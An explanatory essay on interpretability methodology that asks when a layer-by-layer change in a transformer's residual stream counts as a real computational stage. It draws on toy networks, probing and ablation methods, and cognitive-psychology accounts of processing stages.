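# When a layer-wise change in a language model's representations counts as a computational stage

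## What could a stage be in a network where every layer only adds?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Small models have about a dozen layers, and large ones can have around a hundred. After each layer, the network has a list of numbers for every word or word fragment, and researchers treat those numbers as the model's representation of the text at that depth.

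Representations in early layers often carry mostly spelling, tokens and word form, while those in later layers carry more of what the words mean in context. This proposed change is called the surface-to-semantic transition. According to *Transformer Stages*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), Emily Cheng and colleagues found a version of it in the middle layers, where surface features became harder to recover and syntactic and semantic features became easier to recover.

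Many researchers conclude from findings like this that a model works in stages, but they disagree on how many. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) lists proposals with four phases, with three, and with two, in which early layers produce a guess and later layers refine it. These proposals may just divide the same process more or less finely, or their divisions may come partly from the measurements. The design of transformers also gives a reason to doubt that there are stages at all, because each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing the previous layer's output.

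### What a layer does

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a learned table. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors that it derives from theirs, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each token's vector separately and adds its result too. In symbols, with h(l) for the residual stream that enters layer l:

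h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The last two terms together are the layer's update. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the same rule in four steps that show what each part takes as input. The attention part computes its output from a rescaled copy of h(l), and the MLP computes its output from a rescaled copy of the sum of h(l) and the attention output, so one part can depend on another within a single layer. (Some model families run the two parts side by side, and both start from h(l).) After the last layer, the model rescales the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

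Because each layer only adds an update to the state it receives, the network's final state is the embedding plus all the updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own.

A layer that only adds can still remove information, because its update can be the negative of something already in the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the additive structure as a guarantee that information survives and gets refined. Elhage and colleagues say, more accurately, that information persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints of neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that do this.

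Some recent models also depart from the plain sum. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI describes a model that keeps several parallel residual streams for each token and mixes them at every layer:

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

Here X is the stack of streams and F is the layer. A combines the streams into the layer's input, B mixes the streams, and C distributes the layer's output among them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* that frontier developers increasingly adopt such designs.

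This has only a limited effect on the question of stages. DeepSeek-AI requires that B have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns sum to one. Mixing then moves content between streams without changing their total, so the total still changes only by addition. Zhang and colleagues found that constrained mixing improves quality very little over no mixing, and without mixing the updates simply accumulate. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. The plain sum also correctly describes the models that most stage claims are about.

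### The tools

Most claims that a network has stages start from a depth profile, a curve that shows some measurement at each layer. The meaning of the curve depends on what the researcher measured.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a layer's activations (the numbers the network holds there). High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that drawing further conclusions from presence alone requires care.

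The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show which next token the model would predict from that layer. It can underrate a layer that has the right information in a format that doesn't suit the final output step. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found this problem in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. With a separate output step trained for each layer, early layers already gave good predictions that the original output step missed.

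Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. Researchers can then check at which depths a given latent is active, or compare the dictionaries of two layers.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. The score is high when inputs that lie close together at one layer also lie close together at the other.

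Ablation means removing or neutralising a layer or component to see what changes. Unlike the other tools, it interferes with the computation instead of recording it.

A massive activation is an extremely large value in the residual stream, usually on the first token. A single such value can dominate a measure that depends on the length or direction of the whole vector, and the resulting depth profile may then have little to do with the rest of the representation.

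### Two accounts of the same change

From here on, a stage means a run of adjacent layers that does one kind of work and produces a result that later layers depend on. A boundary is the depth at which one proposed stage ends and the next begins. To claim that layers 5 to 12 form a stage is therefore to claim that they do something their neighbours don't, and that the layers after 12 wouldn't work properly without the result.

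Drift is the rival account, in which representations change with depth because similar small updates accumulate. The layers don't specialise, and the order of their updates matters little.

Drift can still change a representation a lot. Suppose a token's vector starts with one unit along a direction for spelling, and every layer adds a tenth of a unit along a direction for meaning. The meaning component equals the spelling component after layer 10 and is twice as large after layer 20. A measure of which component is larger will therefore switch from spelling to meaning at layer 11, even though layer 11 does exactly what layer 1 did.

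Csordás and colleagues ask whether the extra layers in deep models compose earlier results into computations that a shallow model could not perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more steps.

The update rule might seem to answer this in favour of drift. The final state is a sum, and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. But that argument treats the terms as fixed numbers, and they aren't. Written with its input showing, the rule is

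h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F stands for everything layer l computes. The input to F contains whatever earlier layers added. If an early update changes, every later update may change with it, or none may. A layer could respond only to the token's original embedding, which no reordering would disturb, or it could respond only to something that the layer just before it had added. Additivity permits both, so it refutes neither account. The learned weights decide.

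The iterative inference hypothesis, the most developed form of drift, comes from work on residual networks, image classifiers that use the same additive rule. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features instead of computing new ones. If A is a feature's final value and a(k) is its value after the k-th block of layers, then on their account a(k) − A should average zero over the data for every k. The first block gives a rough but unbiased estimate, and later blocks reduce the scatter.

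Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network whose blocks fall into four groups. The average error stayed near zero in the first three groups, but the fourth appeared to underestimate. Within each group, the scatter shrank from block to block. The hypothesis also predicts that deleting or shuffling layers should do only mild damage, though they conceded that a network could learn to depend on a particular order of refinements.

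In their account, a new level of representation begins where the network changes the dimensions of its vectors. The designers of those networks chose where these changes occur. A transformer's residual stream keeps the same width from the first layer to the last, so its architecture doesn't show where a boundary should fall, or whether there should be one.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a version from the training objective. When a layer's update F(h) is small, the loss (the error that training reduces) after the layer is approximately the loss before it plus the dot product of F(h) with the gradient of the loss at h. Training therefore favours updates that make this product negative. Each such update changes the representation slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, much like a step of gradient descent on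 the representation. They measured the angle between updates and gradients in trained image classifiers and found that its cosine was negative in all blocks, as predicted, and most strongly so in the later ones.

The same experiments also produced results that don't fit pure drift. In two of the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, with updates up to twice the length of the vector they were added to. Removing those blocks badly damaged the predictions, while removing most of the later ones had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues, whose paper gave iterative inference its formal basis, concluded that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later blocks tend to refine them.

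On the circuit view, particular components have specialised roles, and later components use what earlier ones produced. The best short argument for this view is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues analysed in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the name "Zoltan Quill", and "Zoltan" appears again later. In the first layer, an attention head adds a record of the previous token to each token's stream, so the stream at "Quill" contains a record of "Zoltan". In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Zoltan" gives a high weight to positions with a matching record, here "Quill", and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. Both heads only add to the stream, but their order is essential because the second head has nothing to match without the first head's addition. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with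 at least two attention layers.

A circuit alone is not enough to make a stage, though. The two heads could be in layers 3 and 20 of a large model, with the layers between them not involved. Layer 20 would then depend on layer 3, but that dependence would not mark a boundary at any layer.

Researchers disagree about how far the two views conflict. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a four-stage account of language models, describes a tension between gradual refinement through overlapping computations and distinct, modular pathways. Balef and colleagues call the hypotheses "non-competing". They seem right about a whole network, which can contain both an induction circuit and a long run of refining layers. But the views do conflict about any given run of layers, because those layers either do distinct work that later layers need or they don't.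 The question therefore has to be answered separately for each proposed boundary.

### A four-layer example

Two very small networks show why recording activations cannot answer this question. Each network has four layers, and each layer only adds to a state of three numbers, (s, a, b). The input sets s, and a and b start at zero.

In network A, layers 1 and 2 each add 0.5s to a, and layers 3 and 4 each add 0.5s to b. Network B has the same first two layers, but its layers 3 and 4 each add 0.5a to b.

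In both networks the state runs through the same values:

| Point in the network | State |
|---|---|
| Start | (s, 0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (s, 0.5s, 0) |
| After layer 2 | (s, s, 0) |
| After layer 3 | (s, s, 0.5s) |
| After layer 4 | (s, s, s) |

The match is exact for every input because a has reached s by the end of layer 2, so half of a equals half of s. In both networks, the updates also turn by a right angle after layer 2, from pointing along a to pointing along b. With any amount of data, a probe, a sparse autoencoder or CKA would give the same depth profile for A and B and show the same boundary. The logit lens would too, provided that the two networks share an output step.

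The networks behave differently when someone intervenes on them. If s = 1 and we swap layers 2 and 3, the order becomes 1, 3, 2, 4. In A, layer 3 still adds 0.5 to b, because it depends only on s, and b ends at 1. In B, layer 3 now runs when a has only reached 0.5, so it adds 0.25 to b. Layer 2 then brings a to 1, layer 4 adds 0.5 to b, and b ends at 0.75.

Deleting layer 1 has a larger effect. In both networks a now stops at 0.5. Layers 3 and 4 still add 0.5 each to b in A, so b reaches 1, but in B they add only 0.25 each, so b reaches 0.5. The most drastic reordering runs layers 3 and 4 before layers 1 and 2. This doesn't change the result in A, where the layers can run in any order. In B, layers 3 and 4 each add half of a to b, so they add nothing when they run while a is still zero.

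| Change, with s = 1 | Final state of A | Final state of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Swap layers 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.75) |
| Delete layer 1 | (1, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Run layers 3 and 4 first | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

Layers 1 and 2 of network B fit the definition of a stage: they build a, and the later layers need it. The same two layers in network A don't, because no later layer uses their result. (A is not a pure case of drift either. Its layers all do the same simple thing, adding half of s, but they put the result in two different places.)

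So activations alone cannot show that later layers depend on earlier ones. Inspecting the weights would show it here, since layer 3 multiplies s in one network and a in the other. A model with billions of weights is too large to inspect this way, so researchers intervene on it instead.

The point extends beyond this small toy network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proved that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions with different representations. Simulations of nonlinear networks supported this result. The paper also found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task. How much freedom trained language models have is an open question. *Representation biases* (2025) takes a sensible working standard from the philosophy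 of neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

A drop in performance after ablation does not by itself show that later layers depended on what was removed. Suppose the output of both networks in the example is a + b, which is 2 without any intervention. Deleting layer 1 lowers it to 1.5 in A and to 1 in B. Both outputs get worse, but A loses only layer 1's own contribution, and its later layers' updates are unchanged. Checking for dependence requires looking at those later updates. Layer 3's update stays at 0.5 in A but falls to 0.25 in B.

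Deleting a layer can change later updates even in a network without stages. A third network, C, has a single number that starts at 0 and a target of 1, and every layer adds half of the remaining gap. Its four updates are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so it ends at 0.9375. If layer 1 is deleted, each remaining layer adds twice what it added before, for a total of 0.875. The later updates depend on layer 1, but all four layers are identical and could run in any order. C is a simple example of iterative inference. Dependence between layers supports the claim that they form stages only if the layers also do different work.

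### Four criteria

A stage claim has to meet four criteria, and each answers a different question.

The boundary is sharp if the change happens within a few layers rather than spreading over much of the network. Networks A and B have equally sharp boundaries, so sharpness alone cannot show that a change is a stage.

To tell B from A, we can test for causal necessity by removing or altering the proposed stage and checking whether later layers then compute something different, and worse.

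The test for functional specialisation is whether the layers inside the run do a kind of work that the layers outside it don't. Network C fails this test, however strongly its layers affect one another.

The last criterion is stability, meaning that the same boundary appears in other models, in copies of one model trained from different random starting points (seeds), and under other ways of measuring. In networks A and B, separate plots of a and b each show a boundary at layer 2, because a rises only up to that layer and b rises only after it. A plot of a + b shows no boundary, because the sum rises by 0.5s at every layer.

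## What makes a division of processing into stages real rather than a convenient description?

It isn't obvious how to combine the four criteria, because a run of layers could do distinct work that later layers need and still have no sharp boundary. Psychologists faced a similar problem long before transformers existed, when they tried to divide the processing between a stimulus and a response into stages. They could observe little except how long the response took.

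### Additive factors

In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a way to find stages from reaction times. The experimenter varies two features of a task, known as factors, and tests every combination. Suppose processing has two stages, A and B, and B starts only when A has finished. The reaction time is then a sum of two durations:

T = T(A) + T(B)

If one factor affects only T(A) and the other affects only T(B), changing both must produce a delay equal to the sum of the delays from changing each alone. So if two factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the setting of the other, there must be at least one stage that both affect.

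In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) applies this to an experiment by Andries Sanders and colleagues. Sixteen people named digits made of dots. Sometimes extra dots degraded the digit, sometimes people had to use switched names, such as "three" for 2, and sometimes they had been awake all the previous night. Sleep loss slowed naming by 17 ms when the digits were intact and by 98 ms when they were degraded. The times below preserve those two delays but are otherwise invented to show the pattern.

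| Condition | Intact digit | Degraded digit | Delay from degrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, usual names | 500 ms | 550 ms | 50 ms |
| Rested, switched names | 600 ms | 650 ms | 50 ms |
| No sleep, usual names | 517 ms | 648 ms | 131 ms |

Degrading the digit slows responses by the same amount whether the names are usual or switched, which suggests that the two factors act on different stages. Sternberg identifies these stages as recognising the digit and selecting the response. A night without sleep changes the effect of degrading the digit but not the effect of switching names, so it seems to slow recognition but not response selection.

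The argument derives additive delays from stages, but the converse doesn't follow. In *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, Stafford and Gurney (2011) offered a counterexample from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour in which a colour word is printed. They claimed that a single-process model of the task produced additive effects. Replying in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, Sternberg (2013) agreed that additivity supports stages without implying them, but he rejected the counterexample. Additivity requires the delay from a conflicting word to stay constant across levels of colour saturation, but the simulated delay ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 in the model's time units across the five levels tested.

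### The cascade model

James McClelland had already given a better counterexample in *On the time relations of mental processes* (1979). In his cascade model, every level of processing runs continuously and passes on its partial results. Robidoux and Besner (2017), in *Reading Aloud*, compare this to water flowing down a flight of stairs. For example, the level that identifies letters sends weak evidence to the level that identifies words long before it has settled on any letter. The two levels do different jobs, but there is no point at which one finishes and the other starts.

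A two-level version shows how this can imitate stages. Each level's activation x moves towards its input at a speed set by a time constant τ:

rate of change of x = (input − x) / τ

Level 1 receives a constant input, level 2 receives the activation of level 1, and the response comes when level 2 reaches 60% of its final value.

| τ of level 1 | τ of level 2 | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 150 ms | 251 ms |
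| 150 ms | 150 ms | 303 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 298 ms |
| 150 ms | 200 ms | 353 ms |

Slowing level 1 adds 52 ms to the response time, and slowing level 2 adds 47 ms. Slowing both adds 102 ms, only 3 ms more than the sum. The digit-naming data deviated from additivity by more than that. The effects nearly add because the average lag through such a chain is exactly the sum of the time constants, even though both levels run at once, and the response time stays close to that lag. McClelland also found that two factors acting on the rate of the same process tend to interact, as they would in a stage model.

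Rival models can produce additive delays only under certain conditions, and richer data can sometimes distinguish them from stage models. Sternberg reports that he and Seth Roberts compared whole distributions of reaction times in five data sets. The distributions were consistent with a stage model with independent stage durations, but not with its competitors, including a version of the cascade model. He also points out that every rival known to produce additive delays still contains distinct processes, with each factor acting on its own process. Additivity is therefore good evidence for distinct processes, but much weaker evidence that one finishes before the next begins.

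Robidoux and Besner describe a finding from experiments in which people read words aloud. The effects of degrading the print and of using rare words interact when the list contains only real words, but add when it also contains made-up words. Their simulations with a leading model of reading, which uses cascaded processing, could not reproduce the whole pattern. They suggest that processing may be staged in some contexts and cascaded in others. If so, one system may have stages for one task and not for another.

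If a transformer resembles a cascade, in which stages overlap, some middle layers may still be processing word form while also contributing to meaning. A depth profile that changes gradually rather than in a step is therefore not evidence against distinct functions, but it is evidence against placing the boundary at a particular layer, such as layer 11.

### Separate modifiability

By 2001 Sternberg had a more general criterion, which he defended again in 2011. Two processes, A and B, are distinct modules if each can change without the other changing. When each process has its own measure, the evidence consists of four findings: factor F changes A's measure but not B's, and factor G changes B's measure but not A's.

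His simplest example is an experiment by Roberts on ten rats that pressed a lever for food. On trials without food, a rat's pressing rate peaked near the time when food would normally arrive. Roberts varied the delay between a signal and food becoming available, and the share of trials with food.

| Change | Effect on time of peak | Effect on pressing rate at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Food after 40 s instead of 20 s | +20 ± 1 s | −1.3 ± 2.5 per minute |
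| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | +1.1 ± 1.0 s | +42 ± 5 per minute |

Sternberg concludes that a clock process is separate from the process that controls pressing. He needs both rows of the table because, with only the first, the pressing rate might have stayed steady simply because it is an insensitive measure. He also warns that a claim of "no effect" requires precise data, since a noisy experiment can miss a large effect.

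In *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's later work, Richard Henson objects that this reasoning goes from modules to the data they would produce, while experimenters usually want to infer modules from data. Nonlinear measures can make that inference fail. Suppose a single process has strength x, normally 5. One measure equals x up to 5 and stays at 5 when x is higher, while another equals x from 5 upward and stays at 5 when x is lower. A factor that lowers x to 3 changes only the first measure, and a factor that raises x to 7 changes only the second. A single process therefore produces all four findings. Applying both factors together can reveal the problem, because their effects on x cancel out and both measures return to 5.

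The criterion that one stage can be changed without changing another is trivial if it refers to layers' weights, since anyone can edit layer 5 without changing the weights in layer 12. It becomes informative when researchers vary the text or the task, as dissociation tests in language models do, and check which layers' processing changes.

Separate modifiability is also compatible with causal necessity, which requires that changing an early stage affects later ones. Sternberg reconciles the two by distinguishing the information a process works on from the operation it performs. In network B from the four-layer example, deleting layer 1 changes layer 3's input and so shrinks its update, but layer 3 still performs the same operation, adding half of whatever a is. A researcher who records only the size of the update would wrongly conclude that the layers aren't separate.

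### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used the strength of connections to divide a system into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts behave almost independently in the short run and affect each other only in an aggregate way in the long run. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles with thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. From then on, each room affects the next only through its overall temperature.

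Applied to layers, the same test is whether later layers depend only on a stage's overall result and not on how its layers divided the work. Network B passes because nothing after layer 2 would change if layer 1 added 0.7s to a and layer 2 added 0.3s, instead of 0.5s each. But this test is weak in a transformer, because later layers read only a running total, not the separate updates.

An introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity* raises the more serious objection that real complex systems also have connections that cut across their hierarchy, which Simon only hoped would matter less. They won't necessarily matter less in a transformer, where dependencies like the one between the two heads of an induction circuit can cross any proposed boundary, so researchers have to measure how strong these dependencies are.

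### Robustness

William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) examines the use of several independent methods to establish that something exists. Suppose three methods each have a 10% chance of falsely showing a boundary near layer 11. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three will do so is 0.1%, but if all three share the same flaw, it stays at 10%.

It is hard to know whether methods are independent. Wimsatt discussed a case from biology in which many mathematical models gave the same result, that natural selection between groups is weak, largely because they shared simplifying assumptions. Similarly, a massive activation can distort several measures of a residual stream at once, so that they agree only because of the distortion. Even ten tools that agreed could not be used to distinguish network A from network B if all of them only recorded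 activations.

Disagreement between methods is not decisive either, since the plot of a + b missed the real boundary in network B.

### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white squares, with some dots flipped at random. A complete list takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are flipped, a description of the squares plus an efficient list of the exceptions takes little more than 73 bits. At 25% the exceptions alone take about 730 bits, and at 50% the description is no shorter than the complete list. On this view, a stage is real to the extent that mentioning it shortens an accurate account of what the layers do.

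This standard is permissive enough that a three-stage and a four-stage account of the same model could both pass. Two descriptions may compress the data about equally well but make different errors, and Dennett accepted that there might then be no further fact about which is right. The standard also doesn't distinguish networks A and B if the data consist only of recorded activations. It can distinguish them if the data also include the effects of deleting or reordering layers, because an accurate description of B, but not of A, must then include the fact that layers 3 and 4 use a.

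### Why layers are a harder case

Sternberg designed his methods to find an order of processing that nobody could see. A transformer's designers fix the order of its layers, so evidence that one layer runs after another is not informative. Sternberg also insists that a stage is an operation that occupies a period of time, not a piece of machinery. For example, a reader might use the same machinery to recognise a letter and then to correct that first guess from the surrounding letters. A standard transformer can't return to an earlier layer while it processes a token, so if it needs the same operation twice, it has to learn it in two places. Dividing the layers into adjacent runs may then hide the fact that both places perform the same operation.

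A layer stack also has no reaction times. Each layer does about the same amount of arithmetic on an easy sentence as on a hard one of the same length, so difficulty doesn't make any layer take longer. Researchers can measure accuracy or loss instead, but effects on reaction time are expected to add because the durations of successive stages must sum to the total, and that reason doesn't apply to accuracy or loss.

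Accuracy may follow a different rule. Sternberg describes work by Richard Schweickert in which a response is correct only if every stage succeeds. If the stages succeed or fail independently, their success rates multiply. Suppose stage A succeeds 90% of the time and stage B 80%, so overall accuracy is 72%. Damage that cuts A to 60% lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points, and damage that cuts B to 40% lowers it by 36. Both kinds of damage together lower it by 48 points, to 24%, rather than by 60, the sum of the separate falls. The effects therefore interact when measured in percentage points but add exactly on a logarithmic scale. Depending on the scale, a researcher could infer one shared stage or two separate ones from the same data, and no general rule shows which scale suits a transformer.

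### Are the criteria jointly required, or a matter of degree?

Psychologists had a similar dispute about mental modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a strict definition in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes how evolutionary psychologists later adopted a looser one and found far more of the mind to be modular. The number of stages in a language model could likewise depend on which definition of a stage we use.

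| Account | Distinct work | Later layers depend on it | Sharp boundary | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive factors | Required | Not required | Required, in time | Evidence |
| Separate modifiability | Required | Not required | Not required | Evidence |
| Cascade | Required | Required | Not required | Not addressed |
| Near-decomposability | Not required | Required, in aggregate | A matter of degree | Not addressed |
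| Robustness | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Main evidence |
| Real patterns | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |

Stages in Sternberg's sense don't have to depend on one another. For example, a person may recognise two unrelated words one after the other only because they can't recognise both at once. Near-decomposability doesn't require the parts of a system to do distinct work, since every room in Simon's example of a building does the same thing.

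A stage, as defined here, must do distinct work, and later processing must depend on that work. Strength on another criterion can't make up for missing either requirement. Network A fails because it lacks the later dependence, and network C fails because it lacks the distinct work. Sharpness and stability are evidence of a stage but aren't required, since a gradual change can still separate two functions, and one model may have a real stage that others lack.

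The two necessary criteria still come in degrees, because layers can be partly specialised and later layers can depend on them a little or a lot. The best way to support a stage claim is therefore to compare each result with what drift would produce. The layers must differ in the work they do in ways that repeated, similar updates would not create. Otherwise, a critic could object that every network has stages to some small extent, which would make the claim empty.

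## How sharp must a boundary be, and sharp in which measure?

A stage can exist without a sharp boundary, but papers that propose stages usually offer one as evidence, by showing a bend or jump in some measure plotted against layer depth. How sharp the change looks depends on the measure as well as the model, so the same layers can produce a step in one measure and a straight line in another.

### Measuring the width of a transition

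We can define the width of a transition as the share of a model's layers over which a measure goes from 10% to 90% of the way between its early level and its late level. A change that takes 3 of 32 layers has a width of 9%, and a measure that rises in a straight line from the first layer to the last has a width of 80%. Researchers have no agreed cut-off between sharp and gradual. The definition requires the measure to level off at both ends, because a measure that is still rising at the last layer has no late level.

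To check whether a profile contains a transition at all, a researcher can fit three curves to it. A straight line has two adjustable numbers. A step has three: the level before, the level after and the layer of the jump. A sigmoid, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, has four: two levels, a midpoint and a steepness. A sigmoid can imitate a step, and over a limited range it can imitate a line, so it will nearly always fit most closely. The comparison therefore has to penalise extra parameters. One common score is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

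AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of layers measured, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted parameters, including one for the noise level. The curve with the lowest score wins. The penalty is heavy when there are few layers:

| Layers measured | Cut in squared error a sigmoid needs to beat a line | Cut it needs to beat a step |
|---|---|---|
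| 12 | 60% | 41% |
| 32 | 16% | 8% |

The test therefore has little power on a 12-layer model. The formula also assumes that the errors at different layers are independent. In a residual stream they usually aren't, because each state contains the one before it, so the scores tend to overstate the evidence for the better-fitting curve.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied this comparison to probe accuracy in twelve language models, looking for the abrupt, all-or-none change that one theory of consciousness predicts in brains. If a step doesn't beat the sigmoid by at least 4 points, Rahbar treats the profile as consistent with both. In a control with shuffled labels, which leave a probe nothing real to learn, the average steepness fell from 113 to 12, so the curves do reflect linguistic information.

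The steepness values are harder to interpret because there are no measurements between layers. A sigmoid of steepness β has a width of about 4.39/β layers, so a steepness of 113 implies a transition that takes 0.04 layers. When the whole rise falls between two adjacent layers, increasingly steep sigmoids fit equally well, and the estimate grows without limit. Rahbar capped it at 300, and 116 of 504 fits (23%) hit the cap, mostly where the input was so corrupted that the probes performed near chance. Among the ordinary transformers, the capped fits account for more than half of the mean steepness of 130. With a cap of 1,000, the mean would have been about 300.

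Rahbar showed that transformers still have steeper profiles than Mamba, an architecture without attention, when the capped fits are left out (a steepness of 77 versus 36). But even a steepness of 36 implies a width of 0.12 layers, and the data can show only that such profiles are one layer wide or less.

### How even updates produce a busy early phase

Many depth profiles plot the cosine between successive states of the residual stream. A low cosine means a layer changed the vector's direction a lot, so a run of low values followed by high ones looks like an active phase followed by a calm one.

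Suppose instead that the layers do nothing but drift. Each adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream, and the stream starts out empty. By Pythagoras' theorem, the state after l layers has length √l, and the next state has length √(l+1). The dot product of the two is l, because the new update contributes nothing to it. So

cos(h(l), h(l+1)) = l / (√l · √(l+1)) = √(l/(l+1))

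where h(l) is here the state after l layers. The cosine is 0.71 at l = 1, 0.82 at l = 2, 0.89 at l = 4 and 0.95 at l = 9. The plot shows a busy early phase and a calm later one, although every layer did the same amount of work. Only the total to which the layers add has grown. A researcher who draws the boundary where the cosine passes 0.9 will find it at layer 5 in any model that works this way, which is 42% of the depth of a 12-layer model and 6% of the depth of an 80-layer one.

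More generally, if an update is perpendicular to the stream and r times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1+r²), which depends only on the update's relative length and not on what the update does. Real models are close to this case. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found updates nearly perpendicular to the stream at all depths in eight models. Plotting the updates themselves avoids the problem, because uniform drift would then give flat lines. Csordás and colleagues measured updates this way and found that the updates' alignment with the stream changes sign near the middle of the network.

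Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out a similar baseline for CKA. Their score, effective depth, is 1 if all L layers arrange the inputs identically and L if the arrangements are unrelated. Even if every layer adds something new, in the form of an orthogonal update of equal size, the score is only 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 at any depth and 1.94 for 32 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, scores about 1.5, and the same architecture with random weights scores about 1.1.

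Fifteen of the sixteen models measured fell at least 20% below the baseline, and the other did too after controlling for massive activations. Correlations between updates largely explained the shortfall, while unequal update sizes did not. Updates can be perpendicular and still correlated in this sense, because CKA compares how they arrange the inputs and ignores rotations. Trained and random networks scored in the same low range. High similarity between the states of different layers therefore results mostly from summing updates, and is little evidence of whether the work is divided among the layers.

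### How a steady rise produces a jump

The next example concerns logits, the output step's scores for each token. Suppose that the logit of the correct token rises by 1 per layer, so that it equals the layer number, while about 49,000 other tokens stay at 0. Together these competitors count as much as a single token with a logit of 10.8, because the natural logarithm of 49,000 is 10.8. The softmax function then gives the correct token the probability

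p = 1 / (1 + e^(10.8 − logit))

| Layer | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.96 |
| 17 | 17 | 0.998 |

The correct token's probability rises from 10% to 90% in 4.4 layers, or 14% of a 32-layer model, which a researcher could take as a boundary around layer 11. The token's logit rises steadily and has no boundary at any layer. Its rank has a boundary at layer 1, where the token moves ahead of all the others and stays there. Whether the same process has a boundary, and where, therefore depends on the measure.

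The probability curve in this example is exactly a sigmoid. So when the measure is a probability, a sigmoid fitting better than a straight line is not evidence against drift, because drift produces a sigmoid. Probe accuracy behaves similarly. If evidence for a property builds up evenly, accuracy stays near chance while the evidence is weak compared with the noise, then climbs, then flattens as it approaches 100%.

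A simple remedy is to plot the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which here equal the layer number minus 10.8 and form a straight line. The equivalent for a probe is the margin by which it prefers one label to another. If the log-odds also jump, say from −5 to 5 within a layer, that layer contributed far more than its neighbours. But log-odds aren't the right measure for every purpose. Neurons in an MLP can stay inactive until their input passes a threshold, so a quantity that rises steadily may still start to affect later layers suddenly. Testing this requires an intervention.

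### How steps average into a ramp

Averaging over tokens can also hide sharp changes. Suppose that each token's representation switches from one form to another in a single layer, but a tenth of the tokens switch at layer 8, another tenth at layer 9, and so on up to layer 17. The average then takes 8 layers to go from 10% to 90% of the full change.

Neuroscientists have long argued about this problem. In their experiments, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. While the monkey decides, the firing rate of neurons in the brain's lateral intraparietal area, averaged over many trials, ramps up or down. Researchers had commonly interpreted this ramp as the gradual accumulation of evidence. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, pointed out that the average would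 look the same if the rate jumped once per trial, at a different time in each.

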